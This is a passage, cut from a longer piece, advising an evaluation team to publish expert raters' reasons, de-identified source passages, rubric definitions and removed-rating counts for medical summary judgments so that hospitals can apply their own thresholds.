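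The fourth expert may have valued something the others ignored, or may have misunderstood the instructions. Readers can tell which only from the experts' reasons, so the team should publish those too, with the source passages they relied on. If the sources are patient records, the team will have to remove identifying details first. In a small hospital, an expert's job title may also reveal who they are.

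The published rubric should state whether evaluators could mark more than one answer, how the form defined "maybe" or "tie", and what evaluators were supposed to do when unsure. In the kidney sentence example, those details determine whether "yes" gets 38 votes or 70. The team should also state how many ratings it removed as careless and by what test, and publish any final label with the ratings behind it. A hospital with a lower tolerance for risk could then apply its own threshold without asking anyone to rate the summaries again.
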